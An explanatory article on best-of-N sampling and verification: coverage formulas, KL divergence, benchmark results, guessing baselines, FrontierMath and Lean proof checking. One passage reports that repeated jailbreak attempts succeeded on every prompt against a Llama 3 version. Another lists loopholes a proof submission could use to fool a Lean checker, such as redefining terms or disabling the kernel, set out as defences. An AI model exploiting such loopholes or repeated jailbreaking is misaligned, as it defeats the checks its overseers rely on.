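# Whether sampling and filtering many outputs can beat the training distribution

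## What it means to beat the training distribution, and how selection does it

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on a large collection of text, code or game records, adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. To produce an output, a computer repeatedly draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The outputs resemble the training distribution, which is the mix of good and bad examples in the training data. A model trained on mediocre answers would therefore seem likely to give mediocre answers.

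Sampling and filtering means drawing many outputs from a model for the same problem and keeping only the best. Each complete output is a candidate, and the model that produces the candidates is the base model. The verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores them, such as a program that checks proofs, a suite of software tests, or a second model trained to give marks. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace the idea to John von Neumann, who in 1951 described how to turn random draws from one distribution into draws from another by throwing some of them away.

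### Three standards of comparison

"Better than the training data" can mean several things, and an answer that meets one standard may fail another. Most experiments compare the kept answer with the model's own typical output, because both come from the same model and the comparison is easy to make. But this comparison leaves out the training data. If the model imitates the data poorly, its selected outputs can beat its typical ones and still be worse than the average answer in the data, so that average is a separate standard. A higher standard is the best of the training data, which can mean either the contributor whose answers score highest on average or the best single answer anyone gave to the problem at hand.

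Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, formalized the best-contributor reading. They imagine several experts who supply equal shares of the data, and a learner with unlimited data that copies the mixture perfectly. The learner's probability for any answer is the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of theirs. If one expert solves 60% of problems and another solves 40%, the learner solves 50%. Because an average cannot exceed its largest member, a perfect imitator sampled without modification never beats the best expert.

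The proof depends on those equal shares. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also considers the more realistic case in which people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each get 90% of questions right in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each averages 50% on an exam split evenly between the two. If lawyers write nearly all the legal text and cryptographers nearly all the cryptography, a model that only imitates this text scores close to 90% on the whole exam, without any selection. Beating every contributor on a broad exam is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and it is more informative to compare the model with the best contributor on each kind of problem.

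The number of attempts matters too. With two independent draws and a verifier that makes no errors, the 50% imitator solves 75% of problems, ahead of the 60% expert. But the expert would solve 84% with two independent attempts and the same verifier, so the model's lead came from the extra draw. This is a reasonable way to win where extra draws are easy to produce, since a computer can generate ten thousand candidates overnight and no expert will write that many answers. Still, anyone who claims to have beaten human experts this way should report the number of draws.

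### The chance of at least one success

Take a problem with right and wrong answers, and let p be the probability that a single candidate is correct. Researchers call this probability pass@1. One draw fails with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each draw succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a hundred draws produce at least one success about 9.5% of the time, and a thousand draws about 63% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 draws, the point at which 0.999^N falls to 0.05. In general, when p is small, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p draws.

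A benchmark contains many problems, each with its own p. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. Average pass@1 does not determine coverage. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in one set on every attempt, while in a second set it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Its average pass@1 is 10% on both. With 100 candidates per problem, coverage is above 99.99% on the first set but still 10% on the second, and more candidates would not raise it. We have to measure a real benchmark to learn which set it resembles.

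Coverage measures how often the sampled outputs include a right answer, but that answer still has to be picked out. The standard way to do this is best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as drawing N candidates independently, having a verifier score each one, and returning the candidate with the highest score. Best-of-N succeeds exactly as often as the candidates include a right answer if the verifier makes no errors, and less often, sometimes much less, if it does.

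### How far the best of N rises above the rest

Many tasks have degrees of quality instead of a plain right and wrong. Suppose the scores of a model's candidates follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 100 is then about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of ten billion about 6.4. A rough upper limit on the expected score of the best of N is the square root of 2 log N standard deviations above the mean, which grows very slowly (log is the natural logarithm). The expected score has no simple general formula, but numerical integration gives it to any precision, and the web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to compute it.

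| Draws (N) | Chance of at least one success when p = 0.001 | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of beating a fresh sample | KL divergence from the base model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 90.9% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 99.0% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.24 | 99.9% | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 3.85 | 99.99% | 8.21 |

The last two columns hold for any continuous spread of scores, bell curve or not, because they depend only on how the candidates rank. To see why, let p(y) be the base model's probability for an output y, let r be that output's score, and let F(r) be the share of the base model's outputs that score r or lower. Assume for now that no two candidates tie. For best-of-N to return y, one of the N draws has to be y, which accounts for a factor of N times p(y). The other N − 1 draws all have to score lower, which happens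 with probability F(r)^(N−1). The best-of-N distribution is therefore

N F(r)^(N−1) p(y),

the form that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, also use. With ten draws, an output at the median becomes about fifty times rarer than it was, since 10 × 0.5^9 is roughly 0.02. An output at the 99th percentile becomes about nine times more common.

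Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work through a case in which the outputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a larger number always scores higher. The winning output y, the best of N draws, then has density N y^(N−1). Any task with a continuous score reduces to this case if we replace each output with the percentile of its score, so the formula gives the percentile of a typical winner for any such task. With a hundred draws, half of all winners score above the 99.3rd percentile of the base model's outputs.

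Since F(r) is never more than 1, selection makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. Block and Polyanskiy prove that the same limit holds for every rule that picks one of N samples, because a rule can only return y if y is among the draws, and the chance of that is at most N times p(y). If the base model gives an answer once in a billion draws, selecting from ten thousand draws will return it at most once in a hundred thousand runs on average, even with an infallible verifier.

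The best of N samples beats a fresh sample from the same model with probability N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best. The same argument applies to the strictest sense of beating the training data, which is beating its best answer. If the data holds M independent answers to the same problem and the model imitates their distribution perfectly, the best of N samples beats the best of those M answers with probability N/(N + M). With ten thousand samples, the model has an even chance against ten thousand human answers and about a 1% chance against a million. An imitator can therefore beat the best answer in the data, but to have an even chance it needs about as many samples as there were human answers.

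The KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far selection has moved the whole distribution. To compute it, take the factor by which each output has become likelier, take its logarithm, and average over the outputs that the selection returns. Here the factor is N F^(N−1), whose logarithm is log N + (N − 1) log F. Among winners, the average of log F is −1/N, by a one-line integral over the density N y^(N−1). The KL divergence therefore comes to

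log N − (N − 1)/N,

or 8.2 nats at N = 10,000. Going from a hundred draws to ten thousand multiplies the cost by a hundred and adds only 4.6 nats.

Gui and colleagues compared best-of-N with the theoretically optimal tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence. The gap was largest at N = 2, where it was less than one percentage point. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adds that, up to a logarithmic factor, no other method that uses sampled candidates and their scores achieves a higher win rate, although more elaborate methods can achieve a higher average score.

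Win rate doesn't measure the size of the gain, because it counts narrow and large wins equally, and it is already at 99% after a hundred draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on the gain. If true scores run from zero to some maximum, the average score can rise by at most that maximum times the square root of half the KL divergence. From about N = 20, this limit exceeds the maximum score, so it no longer constrains the gain. A version for normally distributed scores stays informative. It caps the gain, in standard deviations, at the square root of twice the KL divergence. This cap is 2.7 at a hundred draws and 4.1 at ten thousand, close to the actual gains of 2.5 and 3.9.

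### When candidates repeat or tie

Outputs are discrete strings, and a model may give the same short answer repeatedly. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the KL formula is only an upper limit for discrete outputs, although researchers had long quoted it as an exact equality. They showed that the same is true of the win rate formula. If every output has a different score, the exact probability of returning y is F(r)^N minus G(r)^N, where G(r) is the share of outputs that score strictly below r. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the upper limit on the KL divergence to scores with ties.

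The simplest example from Beirami and colleagues is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. After a handful of draws, best-of-N returns the good one almost every time, so more draws barely help. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 8.2 at ten thousand draws and keeps growing. The win rate, counting a tie as half a win, never exceeds 75%, because the fresh sample is also the good output half the time. The formulas are nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. This is roughly true of long essays or programs but not of "What is the capital of France?", a prompt on which they found the KL formula loose at about twenty draws.

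A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives all accepted candidates the same score. Selection can therefore go no further than the base model's own distribution restricted to the outputs the verifier accepts. Beirami and colleagues analyze the equivalent procedure of drawing until a candidate passes. If a share p of candidates passes, this takes 1/p draws on average, every accepted output becomes 1/p times likelier, and the KL divergence from the base model is log(1/p), or 6.9 nats for p = 0.001. Drawing more candidates after the first acceptance changes nothing unless there is a finer measure for ranking the accepted ones.

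### Why non-zero probability settles little

A typical language model gives every possible string a nonzero probability, so enough sampling will eventually produce any answer, including a proof of any provable theorem. Generating characters at random would eventually do the same. The usefulness of sampling therefore depends on how probable the answer is, and long answers can have extremely small probabilities.

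Suppose an answer needs 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7. All 20 are right with probability 0.7^20, about 0.0008, or once in 1,250 draws. By the 3/p rule, roughly 3,750 draws give a 95% chance of success, which is feasible. If the answer needs 100 such steps, the probability falls to 0.7^100, about three in 10^16, which would take far too many draws. Improving the steps helps far more here than adding draws. At 0.9 per step, the 100-step answer appears about once in 38,000 draws. Checking along the way also helps, and systems that select in stages exploit this. With a verifier that could judge each step separately, getting all 100 steps right would take fewer than 150 short draws on average.

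The weak point of the calculation is its assumption of independence. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied when a trained model puts enough probability on good answers for best-of-N to work. They define the coverage profile as the probability that an answer drawn from the data distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under the data. They prove that best-of-N with about N draws succeeds only if this probability is small. The 0.7^100 problem reappears here in a more general form. If we know only the KL divergence between data and model, the number of draws needed to guarantee success grows exponentially with that divergence, which generally grows with the length of the answer.

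Yet in their experiments, on a small graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence grew in proportion to length while the coverage profile did not, and best-of-N kept working on the longer problems. The average fit got worse, but the model still gave the answers that mattered enough probability for sampling to find them. They also found that further training could keep lowering the KL divergence while the coverage profile deteriorated, so the usual measure of training progress can poorly predict how well a model will do under repeated sampling. One toy task cannot show how errors accumulate in long mathematical proofs, but it does show that exponential decay depends on an assumption about the errors. If one early decision, such as the choice of method, determines most of what follows, a correct 100-step answer may be almost as likely as a correct 20-step one.

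### Where the improvement comes from

If we draw 3,000 candidates for the earlier problem, where p = 0.001, there is a 95% chance that at least one is right. But a candidate picked at random from the 3,000 is right with probability 0.001, the same as a single draw. The entire rise from 0.1% to 95% comes from the information the verifier supplies to separate right candidates from wrong ones. The base model's role is to produce at least one right candidate for the verifier to find.

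Huang and colleagues prove that when scores are imperfect, any selection method must fall short of the best achievable result by some minimum amount, however much computing power it uses. This minimum grows with the scoring error and with how much rarer good answers are under the base model than under the better distribution one is aiming for.

A verifier can supply this information without already having the answer, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two given numbers multiply to a third, but finding two such factors of a large number may be infeasible. Similarly, a proof checker applies fixed rules to each line and doesn't need a method for discovering proofs. However, a single selection can supply only a limited amount of information. Choosing among 10,000 candidates conveys at most log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, while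 the 100-step answer above would need almost 36.

None of these results requires the winning candidate to have appeared in the training data. A model builds its output token by token and can combine pieces that no author put together. Abreu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using facts about invented people and places so that its original training data could not have contained the answers. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts, and each test question required two facts that no single expert knew. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of a book's author when one expert knew who the author was and another knew where that person was born. A model trained on all the experts' texts could answer questions that none of the experts could.

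That is a modest kind of novelty, but it means the candidates can include an answer better than any in the training data. Most strings absent from the data are absent because they are wrong or meaningless, and sampling produces far more of these than new correct answers. Nobody has graded either kind before, so the verifier has to tell them apart by evaluating the answers themselves.

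## How often a right answer appears in ten thousand attempts

Average pass@1 does not determine coverage, so researchers have to measure coverage directly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Monkeys*, using up to 10,000 candidates per problem.

### Five benchmarks, up to 10,000 samples per problem

Brown and colleagues used five benchmarks. Two of them, the grade-school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH, consist of mathematics word problems. The researchers took 128 random problems from each and compared only the final answer with the answer key. MiniF2F-MATH supplied 130 problems written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. CodeContests contains programming-competition problems with hidden test cases. In SWE-bench Lite, a model must resolve a real issue, such as a bug report, in an open-source code repository, and a suite of tests checks the result.

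The main models were two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. SWE-bench Lite needed longer inputs than these could handle, so the researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct for it. Each sample on that benchmark is a whole session of browsing and editing files, and they stopped at 250 samples per issue to limit the cost.

The simplest way to estimate coverage at k samples is to draw k samples per problem once, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Brown and colleagues instead used a formula that was already standard in research on code generation. Suppose n samples of a problem include c right ones. Among all the possible sets of k samples from those n, the share that contains a right one is

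1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The average of this quantity over all problems is the estimated coverage. With one right candidate among ten, half of the sets of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give only 41%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the counting formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value.

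| Benchmark | Model | Coverage with few samples | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% (100 samples) | 98.44% (10,000 samples) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% (1 sample) | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% (1 sample) | 56% (250 samples) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% (1 sample) | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| CodeContests | All eight Pythia models | 0% (1 sample) | 0% (10,000 samples) |

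The MATH figure for Llama means that 126 of the 128 problems had at least one right answer. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, improved more than three hundredfold on CodeContests but still left about 93% of problems unsolved. The Pythia models, an older open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, never produced a working program. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

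On SWE-bench Lite, the best system of the time solved 43% of issues with one attempt at each. DeepSeek's model, which was weaker, solved 56% with 250 attempts per issue, and the benchmark's own tests picked out the successes, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. A developer with a new bug usually has no tests for the correct fix.

### Picking out the right answer

The coverage figures for GSM8K and MATH depend on an answer key, which nobody has for a new question. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing an answer without one: a majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model (a model trained to predict how good an answer is), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

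All three methods leveled off at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose by more than 15 percentage points, but the largest improvement among the methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The majority vote leveled off because a rare right answer never becomes the most common one.

These methods did improve on the model's typical output. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalyzed the samples Brown and colleagues released and found that a single answer from this model is right 27% of the time. Selecting answers without an answer key therefore added about 14 percentage points, and a perfect verifier would have added about 71.

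A better verifier could close part of that gap only if right answers look different from wrong ones. To find out, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct GSM8K answers. More than 90% were valid. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 chains were valid, and three of the other four came from a single problem whose answer key was wrong. So the reasoning contained evidence that a better verifier could have used.

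### Why average coverage rises slowly

Brown and colleagues described the growth of coverage c with the number of samples k by the formula

c = exp(a k^b).

Each model and benchmark has its own fitted values of a and b. When coverage climbs toward 100%, both are negative, so k^b shrinks toward zero as k grows. The curve is close to a straight line over a wide middle range when k is on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in samples adds a similar number of percentage points. Models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways, so moving from one level of coverage to another took roughly the same multiple of samples for a small model as for a large one.

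The formula is approximate, and it fits MiniF2F-MATH worst. Fitting it to Llama's two MATH figures in the table gives a ≈ −2.2 and b ≈ −0.54. With these values, the predicted coverage at ten samples is 52%, compared with Iyengar's figure of 61% from the measured success rates.

The power law is surprising because, on a single problem where each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted each problem separately and found exponential curves. The power law appeared only when they averaged across problems. They saw the same pattern in data on jailbreaking, in which people try repeatedly to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request.

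Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, rises more slowly when problems differ in difficulty. If a benchmark's problems have success rates p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that k attempts all fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). After ten attempts, about 9% of problems remain unsolved. If every problem instead had a success rate of 50%, the same average, only 0.1% would remain. At any k, the unsolved problems are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k, and the number of such problems determines how fast coverage rises.

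Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation for the general case. Suppose the density of problems with success rate p is close to C p^(α−1) when p is small, for some positive constants C and α. For large k, only small values of p contribute to the unsolved share, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Substituting z = pk turns the integral into

C k^(−α) ∫ z^(α−1) e^(−z) dz,

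where the integral runs from zero to infinity and no longer depends on k. The unsolved share therefore falls in proportion to k^(−α). When coverage is high, the unsolved share is almost equal to −log c, so this is the law that Brown and colleagues fitted, with α = −b. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the converse too, under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of pile-up of success rates near zero. Where the pile-up was missing, so was the power law. Attempts to jailbreak one version of Llama 3 succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power of k.

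Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had reached a similar explanation earlier by assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. When he fitted this model to the data from Brown and colleagues, the exponent was typically about 0.35, which means that halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many samples. Levi also showed that the model fits the curves about as well if it instead assumes that attempts at the same problem become less and less independent. The overall curve is therefore not enough to determine which account is right, but the problem-by-problem plots favor differences in difficulty. We should also expect this result, because separate random draws from an unchanging model are independent for any given problem.

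If Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a 27% chance on every MATH problem, ten attempts would give coverage of 96%. Iyengar calculated 61% from the model's actual success rate on each problem. The figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Only two problems had no right answer in 10,000 samples, so the model could solve at least 42 of those 44, though rarely. These problems keep coverage rising after the first hundred samples.

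Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of switching to another model. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B across the MATH problems. If their failures had been independent, mixing samples from the two would have added about 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6. Software agents also share failures. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, 175 submitted systems all failed to resolve the same 26.

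### Forecasts and costs

A reliable forecast from a few dozen samples per problem would avoid the need to draw ten thousand. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make such forecasts by first estimating the distribution of problem difficulty and then deriving the power law from it. On artificial data with a known answer, their relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from ordinary curve fitting. Iyengar tested a related method on real data, using 32 samples per problem from MATH and CodeContests to forecast coverage at up to 8,192 samples. Its average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a fitted power law.

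*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem do not determine coverage beyond n, even with an unlimited number of problems. A problem with no success in 100 attempts might have a success rate of zero, but a problem with a success rate of 0.001 would also have no success in 100 attempts about 90% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, the second problem would almost certainly be solved at least once, while the first never would be. Any forecast from 100 attempts therefore has to assume how many problems of each kind there are.

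The pile-up near zero also affects how best to divide attempts among problems. When α is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because a few extremely hard problems dominate the average. Finishing each problem before starting the next therefore means getting stuck sooner or later. Meir and colleagues propose trying every unsolved problem once per round and dropping each problem once it is solved. Using the SWE-bench Lite samples from Brown and colleagues, they reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than by finishing problems one at a time. However, finishing problems one at a time is a poor strategy to compare against. Giving every problem the same maximum number of attempts, and stopping at the first success, takes no more attempts than working in rounds.

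Sampling a cheap model repeatedly can also cost less than sampling an expensive one once. In 2024, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Brown and colleagues also compared the two Llama models using equal computation. The smaller one had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger one almost always did better on CodeContests. Extra attempts can make up for a weaker model only if its success rate isn't too far below the stronger model's.

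### How much of it is guessing

A model can give the right final answer without solving the problem. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) compared repeated sampling with submitting the same k answers for every problem, chosen because they were the most common in the MATH training set. This list had higher coverage than any of the Pythia models. Pythia-160M's rise from 0.27% to 57% is therefore poor evidence that a tiny model has hidden mathematical ability.

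They also read ten of the correct answers from Pythia-12B, the largest of these models, and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one of those nine, the model answered a question about bicycles correctly after deriving 10 = 4x and wrongly concluding that x = 5.

The objection has less force for stronger models. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the MATH problems and the list covered 73%. A mixture of ten samples from the model and 990 guesses from the list covered 91%, so the first ten samples accounted for three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. Replacing the 990 guesses with model samples added the other 6 points. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about people, places and other entities, the list covered more questions than the models did when the number of attempts was large. Some types of question in that set have few possible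 answers.

The comparison somewhat favors the list, because its thousand guesses are all different, while a model's guesses include repeats, and because the ranking uses knowledge of which answers tend to appear on the benchmark. Still, anyone who has an answer checker and doesn't need the reasoning could submit such a list with almost no effort, so a model's coverage on these benchmarks should count only to the extent that it exceeds the list's.

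This objection applies to benchmarks with short answers from a limited set. Submitting the thousand most common programs would not solve a programming problem, so the objection doesn't apply to the results on CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite, or to the Lean proofs. This difference suggests a second explanation for why the Pythia models did well on MATH, where luck can produce a right answer, but scored zero on CodeContests, where it almost never can.

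Brown and colleagues found mostly valid reasoning, but that does not contradict this, because they examined a stronger model on easier problems. Neither group checked Llama's rare successes on MATH, which account for the rise from 82.9% to 98.44%. Some of those successes may well be lucky guesses.

### How pre-training makes right answers likely enough

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developers train a model to predict the next token, not to have high coverage. *The Coverage Principle*, by Chen and colleagues, explains why this also tends to produce good coverage.

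Best-of-N needs a small coverage profile, meaning that the model gives few of the data's answers 1/N or less of their probability in the data. A small profile is also sufficient if right answers are common enough in the data. Suppose that 10% of the data's answers to each problem are right, and that the model underrates only 1% of all answers by a factor of 100 or more. In the worst case, that 1% consists of all the right answers to a tenth of the problems, and sampling may fail on those problems. On each remaining problem, right answers have a total probability of at least about 0.1% under the model, so by the 3/p rule about 3,000 draws are enough for a 95% chance of finding one.

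Next-token prediction leaves few answers badly underrated because its objective is logarithmic. Training maximizes the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the training examples. Giving an example 1/N of its true probability lowers this sum by log N, compared with a model that matches the data distribution exactly. At N = 100 the loss is 4.6 nats per example. A model with such losses can fit the training data best only if it makes them up on other examples. Chen and colleagues prove that it has little room to do so, because even a model chosen for its fit can exceed the true distribution's score on the training examples only by a limited amount. The best-fitting model can therefore underrate only a small share of answers this badly. Their upper limit on that share shrinks as the amount of data grows, and part of it also falls as 1/log N.

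The KL divergence between data and model can be very high even when coverage is good. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of a rare type, and a simple model estimates how often that type occurs by counting it in 500 examples. The rare type has a 61% chance of never appearing in those examples. If it doesn't appear, the model gives it a probability of zero and the KL divergence is infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of the answers.

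A guarantee based only on the KL divergence D requires roughly exp(D/ε) draws to reduce the failure rate to ε, if the data's own chance of success is reasonably high. With D = 2 nats and ε = 0.1, that is about half a billion draws. The limits that Chen and colleagues derive directly for the coverage profile depend little or not at all on answer length, which fits their graph-reasoning results.

Their main theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting model. Real training makes many small adjustments, each based on a few examples. Their analysis of a simplified linear model shows that this can make coverage worse for longer sequences. Rescaling each adjustment by its size removes the problem in theory. A more basic limitation is that the training data must contain good answers to the kind of task being tested. If Pythia's training data did contain too little competition-level code,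 the theory gives no reason to expect better than the zeros Pythia scored on CodeContests.

### Coverage of models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models start from much higher success rates, and repeated sampling still helps them where single attempts often fail. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) found that the coverage of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 175 LiveCodeBench programming problems rose from 54.8% with one sample to 84.6% with 512. Older benchmarks leave little room for improvement. Meir and colleagues found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b solves almost all of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, within a few attempts.

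Song and Zheng also drew 2,048 samples for each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found a right answer to 29. This number means little by itself, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so listing all thousand numbers would cover every problem. The 87% coverage from just 20 samples per problem is better evidence, since 20 guesses would cover about 2%.

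The same study shows how much computation a coverage figure can hide. The Qwen model is partly made up of many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. After Song and Zheng deleted 80% of the experts, the model still produced right answers to 27 of the 30 problems within 2,048 attempts per problem. But it needed 1,319 samples per problem to reach 87% coverage, and about 60 times as many tokens as the original model.

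Like many users of such models, Song and Zheng allowed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. This gives every other token a probability of exactly zero, so some answers can never appear. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, as samples increase, coverage approaches 100% minus the share of problems whose success rate is exactly zero. In a finite experiment, though, these problems look the same as ones with a tiny success rate, and Song and Zheng avoid claiming that the problems left unsolved are impossible for the model.

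FrontierMath is a harder test, and guessing is useless on it because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. The research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 up to 32 times on the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that coverage rose from 29% to 46%, with diminishing gains. Going from one run to two added 16 solved problems, while going from 16 to 32 added only four. If coverage were approaching 100% along a power law, each doubling would remove the same fraction of the unsolved problems, but that fraction fell from 8% to under 3%.

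Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%. To check, it ran the model 100 more times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and every run failed. This rules out the possibility that many of the unsolved problems have success rates of several percent, but it is weak evidence about rarer successes. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 would remain unsolved after all 132 attempts 88% of the time. Other models had mostly solved the same problems as GPT-5, and all the runs together solved 57%. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web and solved 14 problems that no other model had solved.

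A flattening coverage curve for one model is a poor guide to what its successors will solve. All models before GPT-5.2 Pro had together solved 13 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four others in a single run. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38% of the problems, and that all runs of all models up to then had solved 42%. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on a revised version of the tier.

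## Formal proofs, where the checker accepts almost no wrong proof

Picking out the right answers on MATH required an answer key, which doesn't exist for a theorem no one has proved. A proof checker can verify a proof without one if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, which the MiniF2F-MATH problems use.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, like the types that mark values in an ordinary program as numbers or text. A proof of the statement is a value of that type. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*: if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The proof of this statement is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. To check the proof, a program only has to confirm that the function returns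 a value of the right type, which is mechanical.

People rarely write these functions by hand. They write tactics, short commands that split a goal into parts or solve a routine inequality, and Lean assembles the full function from them. The assembling software is large, and anyone can extend it, but a mistake there can't make a false theorem pass because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished function from scratch. The kernel's result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how many earlier attempts failed.

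With a checker that accepts no wrong proofs, the success rate of best-of-N equals coverage. Suppose a model finds a proof once in a million attempts. By the 3/p rule, three million attempts give a 95% chance of finding one, and that proof is as certain as one the model finds every time. But checking three million candidates at one second each takes about 35 days on one processor, or 50 minutes on a thousand.

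Sampling and filtering proofs works only if the checker is extremely strict. If about one candidate in a million were right and the checker accepted one wrong proof in 10,000, it would accept about a hundred wrong proofs for each right one, and an accepted proof would be right only about 1% of the time. The precision ceiling, which matters so much for program code, would then be very low.

Selection also keeps candidates that pass through a loophole. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the main loopholes for Lean. A submission might prove a theorem that only resembles the target, redefine a term so that the target becomes trivial, assume the result as an axiom, or switch off the kernel during compilation. They therefore use Comparator, a program from the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. Comparator requires the theorem and every definition it depends on to match a trusted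 copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again in isolation.

That leaves bugs in the kernel itself. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

### AlphaProof's training

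Hubert and colleagues first trained AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding Lean proofs, to imitate existing text and proofs. They trained its 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

To improve further, AlphaProof needed more problems to practice on, but people had translated relatively few into Lean. The researchers collected about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate them. They started with about 2,500 expert translations, then improved the translator by selecting from its own output. It translated problems that experts had already translated, and a weak version of AlphaProof tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the expert's. Only translations proved equivalent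 were added to the translator's training data. The researchers produced several translations of each problem, which gave them about 80 million formal statements.

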